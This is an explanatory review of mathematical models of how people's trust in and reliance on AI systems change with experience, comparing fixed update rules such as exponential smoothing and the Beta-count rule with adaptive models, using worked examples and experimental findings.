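# Modelling how people's reliance on AI changes over time: fixed update rules and adaptive behavioural models

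## What reliance is and what a model of it must describe

People change how much they rely on an AI system as they use it. They check its work less after a run of good answers and more after a bad one, and some stop using it altogether. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) write equations to describe these changes. The simplest equations apply one fixed rule to every user. Adaptive models let the rule vary with the person, the task or the history of use, which seems more realistic but takes more data to fit.

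Suppose a bookkeeper starts using an AI assistant to sort expense claims. In the first week, the bookkeeper compares every entry with its receipt. Nearly all the entries are right, so by the third week the bookkeeper checks only the large sums. Then the bookkeeper discovers that the assistant has booked a refund as an expense, checks everything again for a few days, and eventually settles into checking every refund but no train tickets. A good model of reliance would reproduce the gradual decline in checking, the sudden increase after the error, the partial return of reliance, and the final difference between refunds and train tickets. It would also allow for a colleague who saw the same error and gave up on the assistant for good.

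### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of using or following an AI's output, or delegating to the AI, when deciding or acting. It differs from trust, which is an attitude about how well a person expects the AI to perform. The distinction owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention becomes use only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust a controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on also affect this process.

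A much-cited 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk to form the intention. Defining trust as the attitude is more useful for modelling because it separates the expectation from everything else that affects behaviour.

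Reliance can change while trust stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeper expects the assistant to be right on nine claims in ten. Checking a claim takes one minute, and a wrong entry normally takes five minutes to repair. Checking then saves half a minute of repair work per claim on average, which is less than the minute it takes, so the bookkeeper lets the entries through. A week before an audit, a wrong entry would take up two hours. Checking now saves twelve minutes per claim on average, so the bookkeeper checks everything, while still expecting the assistant to be right just as often.

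Studies of real users also find gaps between trust and reliance. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which task complexity and uncertainty changed people's reliance on an AI but not their trust in it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues tested 223 dermatologists and found that self-reported trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in reliance, so a model that predicted these doctors' trust exactly could still have predicted their reliance poorly.

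Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right and would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Whether heavy reliance is a fault depends on how good the machine is.

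### How researchers measure reliance

Most laboratory measures of reliance come from a three-step procedure called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the steps: the person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice, and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. Researchers can see the advice's influence by comparing the two answers. However, the procedure also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, which a chatbot user at home doesn't have to do.

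Two simple measures follow from it. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the AI's answer. They can give very different pictures of the same people. The dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues studied each judged 24 images of skin lesions, with an AI that was right on 19 of them. Their 5,352 judgments fell out like this:

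| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 2,847 |
| right | right | wrong | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | 487 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 82 |
| wrong | right | right | 139 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1,245 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 3 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 543 |

The doctors' final answers matched the AI's in 67% of cases, but this overstates their reliance on it, because most of that agreement existed before they saw the advice. In the 1,953 cases where doctor and AI first disagreed, the doctor switched in 221, or 11%.

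The measured rate of over-reliance depends just as much on how it is counted. One convention counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice, and by that count the doctors over-relied in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. This figure is somewhat inflated because the scoring treated undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. Another convention considers only the cases where the doctor started out right and the AI was wrong, which gives 82 of 569, or 14%. Two measures now common in this research are based on the second convention. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started wrong moved to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started right kept their answer despite wrong advice. The doctors scored 10% on the first and 86% on the second, so their problem was mostly under-reliance.

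Where answers are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of advice of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Suppose a dermatologist puts the chance that a lesion is malignant at 70%, the AI says 83%, and the dermatologist moves to 75%. The weight of advice is (75 − 70)/(83 − 70), or about 0.38. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints the ratio inverted, which would give 2.6.) *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the measure is useful because it distinguishes people who moved towards the AI's answer from those who were already close to it.

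The ratio can take meaningless values when the advice is close to the first answer. With a first answer of 70, advice of 71 and a final answer of 75, it is 5. Researchers limit these values in different ways. Küper and colleagues cut them off at −1 and 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the first answer and the advice are less than five units apart and limits the rest to between 0 and 1, which gives 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Averaging the ratio also hides differences between people. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way towards the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it and six ignored it, and a model of individuals should treat those as very different groups. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) addresses this by looking first at whether participants changed their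 answers, and then at how far those who did moved.

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have no first answer from the person to compare with the final one, so they look at delegation and checking instead. In automated driving, *How Can I Trust You?* counts it as reliance when drivers keep the system switched on and watch the road less. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists the opposite behaviour, taking back control, as a separate measure.

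A model of reliance needs more than one quantity for checking, because people can approve fewer actions in advance while interrupting more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this pattern among users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to stepping in when needed.

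People can also check a chatbot's answers without distrusting it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found practically no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = .01, 95% interval −.15 to .17). The survey measured each with a single question, and the correlation became −.12 when Pyae removed five people who had given the same response throughout, so a weak link may well exist. A strong link looks unlikely, at least among the mostly young and technically trained people who took part. Chat logs alone cannot show whether checking reflects distrust, because they record what users type next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, reveal little of what users believe or later decide.

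### States, parameters and update rules

A state is a quantity that changes as a person uses the AI, such as the bookkeeper's expectation that the next entry will be right. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour and call it latent. A parameter is a number that governs how the state changes or how it affects what the person does. An update rule is the equation that calculates the next state from the current state and the latest experience.

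If the bookkeeper's expectation is 0.6 and the assistant gets an entry right, which counts as 1, the gap is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.25, one experience closes a quarter of the gap, so the expectation rises to 0.7. An error, which counts as 0, would then lower it to 0.525. The expectation is the state and the learning rate is a parameter. A second equation must convert the expectation into a probability of checking. It usually has another parameter for how erratic the person is, because the same bookkeeper with the same level of trust will check on Monday and not on Tuesday.

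Reliance also affects what evidence a person gets about a machine. Lee and See describe a loop in which people tend not to use a machine they distrust, so they see little that would change their minds. A small difference in initial trust can therefore leave one operator on fully automatic control and another on fully manual. People also monitor a machine less when they trust it, so their trust can keep growing through occasional faults. The strength of the loop depends on the machine. An operator can watch a display that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but has to hand over the pump to see how an automatic pump controller performs. A modeller therefore has to know which errors the bookkeeper noticed, because an unnoticed error affects the bookkeeper's trust as a success would.

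### Three senses of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" in at least three senses. In the simplest, parameters differ between people. One bookkeeper with a learning rate of 0.5 quickly reduces or restores their reliance on the AI, while another with a rate of 0.05 hardly reacts. Researchers call lasting differences of this sort heterogeneity. In the second sense, parameters differ between contexts, so the same person reacts strongly to an error on a refund but barely reacts to one on a train ticket. In the most demanding sense, the rule itself changes with experience, so an error in the sixth month reduces reliance less than the same error in the first week.

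Some evidence supports that last kind of change. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, reports that growing familiarity with an AI system made participants more tolerant of its errors, and that early experiences could anchor their later behaviour. Models of this type can be fitted, at least in good conditions. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) presents a method that lets people's parameters change over a series of decisions. In a test on 19 simulated participants, the method's estimated ranges contained the true group average for six of the seven parameters.

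These senses are easy to confuse. For the two bookkeepers with constant learning rates of 0.5 and 0.05, the average gap between expectation and outcome shrinks by 28% after the first experience, 21% after the second and 15% after the third. This looks just like one person whose learning slows down, although neither bookkeeper's does. Only data that follow individuals can distinguish the two cases. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) considers a further possibility, that for some people the evidence does not change the reported belief at all.

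### What the models are for, and four tests of realism

Some researchers build these models to explain behaviour, since a fitted learning rate compactly describes how someone reacts to success and failure. Others want to simulate users before a product is released, for example to see whether a rare but serious error would drive people away. Still others want an assistant that adjusts to its user. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that offers or withholds a recommendation according to a model of the person receiving it. These aims call for different kinds of accuracy. A simulation can be useful if it gets the spread of behaviour across a population right, even if it gets every individual wrong, but an assistant with one user needs accurate predictions about that person.

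Four tests help to judge how realistic a model is. The most familiar is held-out prediction, where the researcher tests the model on choices, people or tasks that were not used to fit it. A good fit to the original data is only weak evidence that a model is realistic. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for every choice a person made, which fits those choices perfectly but cannot predict any others.

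Model recovery checks whether the data could have identified the right model. The researcher simulates data from a known model and sees whether the fitting method picks that model. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of people choosing between two slot machines, using 1,000 choices per simulated person. When choices were noisy, the method picked the most complex model, which had four parameters, for only 30% of the datasets that model had generated. When it did pick that model, it was right 97% of the time. So when fixed and adaptive rules are compared, the simple rule may fit best only because the data were too limited to show anything else. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) also reports that when the fullest model had generated the data, the fitting method often picked simpler models that it contained.

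The parameters need a similar check. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the correlation between true and recovered values fell from 0.97 for a model with one parameter to 0.44 for a model with nine. Learning rates can be hard to estimate even in small models. In the simulations in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), estimates for true rates above 0.5 depended mostly on how noisy the responses were. None of these studies concerns reliance on AI, but parameters are hardly easier to recover from reliance experiments with few judgments per person, such as the one in which the dermatologists made 24 each.

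Transfer, where a model fitted to some people and tasks is applied to others, is a harder test. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes over time, and 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. A learning rate estimated from an hour of unfamiliar puzzles may not hold for a radiologist in their sixth month of using a diagnostic tool. Transfer to new people is harder still for models with individual parameters, because they have none for a newcomer and must start from the group's.

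The remaining test is whether the model reproduces known patterns of behaviour when run on its own. A model can predict well and still fail this test. Wilson and Collins retell a case in which a simulated learner had an option that was good at first and later turned bad. A model that only repeated earlier choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than one that responded to wins and losses, because the learner often repeated its choices. But the repeating model ignored rewards, so it could not switch when the good option turned bad. A similar model of the bookkeeper would predict most days correctly but miss what happened after the refund.

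## Fixed update rules and what they predict

A fixed update rule is the same for every person, task and moment. Most such rules model trust, because researchers can ask people to rate it after every trial, but some model reliance directly.

### Lee and Moray's time-series model

An early and influential rule came from a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump responded inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

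Lee and Moray began with a regression that predicted trust from the plant's performance and any fault on the same trial. As Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out, this left out earlier trust, earlier performance and earlier faults. The time-series model that followed includes all three:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + e(t)

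Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance (its output divided by its input), F(t) indicates whether a fault occurred, and e(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over, and φ₂ and φ₃ adjust how much the previous trial's performance and fault still count.

Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.6, A₂ is −2 and φ₃ is 0. A fault then lowers trust by 2 points at once, and the loss shrinks to 1.2 points on the next trial and 0.72 on the one after. If φ₃ is −0.3 instead, the loss shrinks from 2 points to 0.6 and then to 0.36. So φ₃ affects how much of the loss carries over to the next trial, and φ₁ alone determines how quickly it fades after that.

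*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis on the same simulated plant, confirms that the effects of faults were spread over several trials. A time-series model of trust and self-confidence, combined with "individual biases", explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result. These figures are high, but even this early model needed a constant for each person, the bias, which corresponded to the operator's general attitude towards automation.

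Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray's model doesn't explain why the influences on trust should form a weighted sum, and that it suits only settings where the modeller can measure performance and faults as the experiment did. The experiment's juice plant had an output-to-input ratio on every trial, but a chatbot that helps with a cover letter has no such measure, and its user may never learn whether the letter contained a fault.

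### Exponential smoothing

The simplest rule has one parameter:

r' = a·r + (1 − a)·x

In this equation r is the person's present reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the bookkeeper lets an entry through unchecked. The latest outcome, x, is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The new reliance is r', and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that survives. Rearranging the terms gives

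r' = r + (1 − a)·(x − r)

which is the learning-rate rule from the previous section, with 1 − a as the learning rate. A model with a = 0.8 and a model with a learning rate of 0.2 are the same model.

The rule gives older outcomes less weight. With a = 0.8, the latest outcome has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. An outcome's weight halves after about three more outcomes. After ten outcomes, the person's starting value accounts for 11% of the current value.

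Several models of trust turn out to be versions of this rule. In one by Jonker and Treur, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues summarise, the change in trust is proportional to the gap between the latest experience and present trust. Gao and Lee smooth two quantities side by side. One is trust, which moves towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and the other is self-confidence, which moves towards the operator's belief about their own manual skill. The preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. If both change at the same learning rate, so does the preference:

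preference' = (1 − s)·preference + s·(belief in automation − belief in own skill) + noise

where s is the learning rate. In this model an operator can stop using a machine whose performance has not changed at all, simply because the operator has become better at the job.

### Linear state-space models

A linear state-space model generalises exponential smoothing from one hidden quantity to several. Each quantity's next value is a weighted sum of all the current values and the latest input. Another weighted sum converts the hidden quantities into what the researcher observes, such as a trust rating.

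Akash and colleagues extended Jonker and Treur's rule in this way, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out:

T' = T + α_e(E − T) + α_c(C − T) + α_b(B − T)
C' = (1 − γ)C + γT

T is current trust and E is the latest experience. C is cumulative trust, a slow-moving average of past trust levels, and γ sets how quickly it changes. B is an expectation bias, a fixed preconception about this kind of machine. The three α terms are the rates at which trust moves towards experience, cumulative trust and bias. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions* describes a model with the same three components and estimates its parameters from two experiments, with 581 and 333 participants.

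The extra quantities change the predictions. Suppose a person's trust and cumulative trust are both 0.9, α_e and α_c are 0.2, and α_b is zero. If the AI makes an error, trust falls to 0.72. After one success it rises to 0.81, compared with 0.78 under exponential smoothing with the same learning rate. Trust recovers faster because of the AI's good record, as it might with a colleague who makes one mistake after years of good work.

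The bias has a permanent effect on trust. If the AI keeps performing at level E, trust settles at (α_e·E + α_b·B)/(α_e + α_b), which lies between the AI's performance and the person's bias B. With E = 0.9, α_e = 0.2 and α_b = 0.05, trust settles at 0.82 for a person with a bias of 0.5 and at 0.9 for a person with a bias of 0.9.

### The Beta-count rule

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, took a different approach, in which a person keeps two running counts, α for successes and β for failures. A success adds w_s to α, and a failure adds w_f to β. Predicted trust is the success count's share of the total:

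trust = α / (α + β)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two such numbers. The curve narrows as the counts grow, so the model represents how settled a person's trust is as well as how high it is. The starting counts, α₀ and β₀, describe what the person believed beforehand. Starting counts of 1 and 1 give a trust of 0.5, as do counts of 50 and 50, but the next outcome changes trust readily in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

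When w_s and w_f both equal 1, the Beta rule is exponential smoothing with a learning rate that shrinks with each outcome. If both counts start at 1, the user's expectation moves a third of the way towards the first outcome, a quarter of the way towards the second, and a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. A user who follows this rule will react strongly to early errors and mildly to later ones, so they will seem to adapt even though the equation never changes and can be the same for everyone.

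### What one failure in ten does

The rules differ most clearly in how the order of outcomes affects their predictions. Suppose an AI gets nine tasks right and one wrong, and the person starts at 0.5.

| | Nine successes, then the failure | The failure, then nine successes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, a = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Beta rule, starting counts of 1 and 1, equal weights | 0.83 | 0.83 |

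Under exponential smoothing, nine successes raise reliance from 0.5 to 0.93, and the failure then cuts it by a fifth to 0.75. If the failure comes first, reliance falls to 0.4, and the nine successes then raise it to 0.92. The failure has a weight of 20% when it is the latest outcome but less than 3% after nine more outcomes, so a person who follows this rule judges the AI mostly by its recent performance.

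After nine successes and one failure, the Beta rule gives a trust value of (1 + 9)/(2 + 10), or 0.83, whether the failure comes first or last, because it weights every outcome equally, however old. The order does affect trust along the way. A failure at the start lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33, while a failure after nine successes lowers it only from 0.91 to 0.83.

Neither rule lets first impressions outweigh later evidence. If people who saw the failure first ended up relying on the AI less than people who saw the failure last, both rules would be wrong.

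A long memory becomes a weakness when the AI changes, for instance when its developer replaces the underlying model. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 of 100 tasks, then gets worse and is right on only five of the next ten. Exponential smoothing from 0.9 lowers reliance to about 0.54 on average, close to the new accuracy, while the Beta rule still gives 0.86. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant ability. A modeller can fix the slow response by shrinking both counts a little before each new outcome, but the learning rate then stops falling and the model behaves much like exponential smoothing.

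### Which rules let failures weigh more

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) criticises linear models for responding symmetrically to good and bad performance, when many people seem to lose trust faster than they regain it. The criticism holds for a rule with a single performance term. It applies only partly to Lee and Moray's model, which gives faults their own weight, so a fault can lower trust even when the plant's output doesn't suffer.

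Williams and colleagues propose a switched linear rule, which uses one set of coefficients when performance is below a threshold and another when it is above. They tested it on 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. For the largest group, about three-fifths of them, the fitted coefficient on performance was 24.2 below the threshold and 8.9 above it, so a shortfall changed trust almost three times as much as an equal surplus. A third of participants fell into a "pessimistic" group whose trust was quick to fall and slow to rise, and 8% showed the opposite pattern, so no single asymmetry would have suited everyone.

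The Beta rule has separate weights for successes and failures, so the two can affect trust unequally. Guo and Yang illustrate this with w_s = 20 for successes and w_f = 50 for failures. With these weights, a person's trust in an AI that is right 90% of the time eventually settles at about 0.78, well below the AI's accuracy.

Plain exponential smoothing can produce large drops in reliance after failures even though it gives failures and successes equal weight, so such drops don't prove that people weight failures more heavily. If r is current reliance and a is the weight on past reliance, a failure lowers reliance by (1 − a)·r and a success raises it by (1 − a)·(1 − r). At a reliance of 0.9, a failure changes reliance nine times as much as a success, because reliance is 0.9 above its minimum and only 0.1 below its maximum.

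Yang and colleagues asked 75 participants to recognise pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. On average, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct advice and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after wrong advice. In the two comparisons that varied only whether the advice was right, falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as rises. Exponential smoothing, which gives failures no special weight, would produce these ratios at trust levels of about 72 and 76, with a learning rate of 5 or 6%. Those levels are within the range of the three groups' average trust at the end of the experiment (57, 74 and 82), so the rule would account for most of the results. It also predicts larger falls and smaller rises in the groups with higher trust, but the aid's reliability had no detectable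 effect on either. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Guo and Yang's estimates are better evidence of a separate weight for failures, because their equation already takes the level of trust into account. They found that w_f was larger than w_s for most people. Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, also report stronger changes while trust was falling than while it was building, among 32 people who took batteries apart with a virtual robot. While trust was building, it was related to how reliable, dependable and predictable the robot seemed, but while trust was falling, it was not. A separate weight for failures changes only how strongly people respond, so it cannot reproduce this change in what they respond to.

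### Which rules let trust stabilise

Guo and Yang argue that linear rules fail to capture how trust stabilises with experience. This is true if "stabilises" means that trust fluctuates less over time, but average reliance does settle under a linear rule. If an AI is right 90% of the time, exponential smoothing brings average reliance to 0.9. With a = 0.8, individual values keep varying around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every error cuts reliance by a fifth, however many outcomes came before it. Under the Beta rule the fluctuations shrink, and after 100 outcomes another failure lowers trust by less than 0.01.

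Researchers can't use a group average to tell these cases apart. If people see errors at different times, their jumps cancel out and the average levels off under either rule. Guo and Yang cite an earlier study in which a linear model described how an average person's trust stabilised. They base their argument on individual records from 39 people who monitored drones for 100 trials, most of whom changed their ratings a lot at first and less later. When fitted to each person's ratings, the Beta rule had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model that used only performance history.

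| Rule | Separate weight for failures | Does order matter? | Do jumps shrink with experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray's model | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential smoothing | no | yes | no |
| Linear model with cumulative trust and bias | no | yes | no |
| Switched linear rule | yes | yes | no |
| Beta-count rule | yes | no | yes |

### Four testable predictions

If one fixed rule governed everybody, four things should follow, and experiments can check each of them.

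Both rules predict that every outcome changes a person's trust. Under exponential smoothing the change is (1 − a)·(x − r), which is zero only if the person was already certain of the outcome. Under the Beta rule the change is never zero, but it soon becomes too small to show on a rating scale. If a person saw several clear errors early on and reported the same moderate trust throughout, those reports would contradict both rules.

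Under exponential smoothing, two people with the same reliance who see the same outcome should change by the same amount. Under the Beta rule, this holds only if their counts also match, because larger counts make trust harder to move. People who start with different levels of reliance should converge if they see the same outcomes, since exponential smoothing multiplies the gap between them by a factor of *a* after each outcome. With *a* = 0.8, a gap of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.04 after ten shared outcomes. Differences can still last if people see different outcomes, for instance because someone who distrusts the AI stops using it. A fair test therefore has to show everyone the same outcomes whether or not they follow the advice.

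Fixed update rules predict that trust recovers from a failure along a set curve. Under exponential smoothing with a = 0.8, someone whose trust is 0.9 drops to 0.72 after a failure. Successes then raise it to 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91, so five are enough to restore it, whether the failure comes in the first week or the sixth month. Under the Beta rule with equal weights, it takes nine successes to make up for one failure at a trust of 0.9, however much history the person has. If failures count two and a half times as much as successes, it takes 23. The cause of the failure should make no difference under either rule, so trust should recover at the same speed after a misread receipt as after an invented one if the modeller has coded both as 0.

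The effects of confidence, risk and difficulty should simply add up. The usual way to bring such influences into a linear rule is to give each its own weight:

reliance = r + b₁·self-confidence + b₂·risk + b₃·difficulty

If b₂ is −0.2, raising the risk from 0 to 1 lowers reliance by 0.2 for both a confident expert and an unsure novice. But the expert can respond to high risk by doing the task alone, while the novice may have no better option than the AI. To capture that difference, the rule needs a term that multiplies risk by self-confidence.

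Muir defined trust in a machine as the sum of three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. In a sum, high scores on two expectations can make up for a zero on the third, so someone could place a good deal of trust in a highly competent machine even if they expected it to fail in its responsibilities. Muir also suggested adding the products of the expectations to the model. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, this version may well be more accurate, but it has eight coefficients instead of none.

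The picture-recognition experiment offers a small test of additivity. When the person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the person ended up wrong and by 3.7 if they kept their answer and ended up right. When the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, trust rose by 1.6 points if the person ended up wrong and by 1.9 if they ended up right, a difference that Yang and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The final result seems to matter more when the AI has made a mistake, although the two comparisons also differ in whether the person's first answer was right. A rule whose only input is whether the AI was right would predict the same change in trust for both outcomes within each comparison.

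### The case for simple rules and the charge of unrealism

The main argument for fixed rules is that they need little data. Exponential smoothing has two unknowns, the starting point and a, and the Beta rule has four. A researcher with 40 ratings per person can hope to estimate these, but the chance of recovering the true values falls quickly as parameters are added. A fixed rule also gives predictions for people who weren't in the study.

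Williams and colleagues defend linear models because, despite some loss of realism, such models make the relationships between variables easy to see. For example, their fitted coefficients on performance are negative in the pessimistic group, so above or below the threshold, better performance lowers trust. This odd result is visible in the table of coefficients but would be much harder to find in a neural network. Williams and colleagues also found that letting trust depend on its last two values instead of one made little difference to the predictions for any participant. Simple equations are also convenient for robots that plan around their user's trust.

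Critics reply that fixed update rules are too simple to describe how people behave. Alhaji and colleagues argue that dynamic models strongly simplify trust and leave out many relevant influences. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, list fixed update rules and "unrealistic" linear modelling among the field's simplifying assumptions, and argue that real reliance varies far more with the person and the context than these assumptions allow.

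This criticism applies more to the fixed numbers than to the equations, as a study by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, suggests. They asked 200 people to judge over 50 trials whether an AI was right, given only its stated confidence. For some participants the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and for others its confidence was reversed, so that it was more often right when it sounded unsure. Their model first converts the AI's confidence c into the accuracy v that the person expects:

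log-odds of v = b + w·(log-odds of c)

Baseline trust is b, and w is how much attention the person pays to the AI's confidence, c. The person expects the AI to be right with probability v. After each trial, b and w each change by a learning rate times the prediction error, which is 1 − v if the AI was right and −v if it was wrong. The change in w is also multiplied by the log-odds of c, ln(c/(1 − c)). Suppose the AI is 90% confident, v is 0.8, and the AI is wrong. With learning rates of 0.2, b falls by 0.16 and w by 0.35, so the person trusts the AI less in general and pays much less attention to its confidence.

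This error-correcting rule reproduced the average learning curves in all four conditions and matched 75% of individual judgments, though Li and Steyvers had fitted it to those same judgments. They also let the starting points and learning rates differ between people, and the estimates varied widely. The learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after successes with the overconfident AI, but 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after successes with the underconfident AI. A rule that always gave errors more weight than successes would therefore have been wrong for the underconfident AI group.

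In the last 20 trials, 44% of people using the reversed AI were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, people who had learned the reversal changed w at a rate of 0.50, and those who hadn't changed it at 0.015. Li and Steyvers had grouped people by how well they did, so some difference in learning rates was inevitable, but a thirtyfold difference is hard to reconcile with a single learning rate for everyone.

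## Laboratory experiments that follow people trial by trial

Fixed update rules predict that every outcome shifts a person's expectation of the AI, and that the shift is the same size for people with the same history. Researchers can check both predictions by asking people after every trial what they expect.

### One AI, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in one of six orders, and the AI's errors fell at random within each set of ten.

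On every trial, people either answered alone or let the AI answer. The screen showed the correct answer and the AI's answer, so even those who had answered alone saw how well the AI did. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time, and how confident they were in their own ability.

Biswas and colleagues judged whether people changed their minds enough by comparing each change with the one prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Applying the formula requires knowing how firmly a person holds the starting belief, so before each task the researchers asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong.

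Suppose someone starts at 60% and expects to go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. These replies match a Beta-count rule with starting counts of 5.4 and 3.6, as if the person had already seen nine outcomes. The prescribed change on trial t is then

Bayesian step = (outcome − current Bayesian belief) / (n₀ + t)

where n₀ is the number of imagined earlier outcomes, here nine. A right answer on the first trial calls for a rise of (1 − 0.6)/(9 + 1), or 4 points.

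Biswas and colleagues then regressed people's reported changes on these Bayesian steps. A slope of 1 would mean people moved as far as the formula prescribes, and a slope of 0 would mean they ignored the evidence. The slope was 0.52. Since the Bayesian steps come from people's own hypothetical answers, they moved about half as far as they had said they would. But those answers were often incoherent, and fewer than half of the 720 blocks of ten trials passed the strictest checks. With looser checks, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49.

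Belief in the AI strongly predicted delegation. In a regression that included both belief and self-confidence, each 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegating by 21%, and each 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by 14%. (The paper's introduction says that self-confidence did not matter once the analysis controlled for belief, but it did in the regressions.) Belief had nearly twice as much effect on the log-odds of delegating in the grammar task as in the picture task. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people already delegated picture questions often. Whatever the reason, an equation that converts belief into reliance would need different weights for the two tasks.

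When people are unsure of their own answers, they can follow an AI despite its bad record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful assistant persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it on the first trial. By the fourth trial, after people had seen how it performed, the figure had fallen to 35%. On a final trial, where people were less sure of their own answers, it rose to 61%. A rule that tracked only the assistant's record would have predicted a figure closer to 35%.

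### How much people carry over to the next task

Biswas and colleagues found that when people finished one task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. They conclude that people form an overall impression of the AI. A rule with a single running expectation would carry over all 10 points, and a rule that starts afresh with each task would carry over none.

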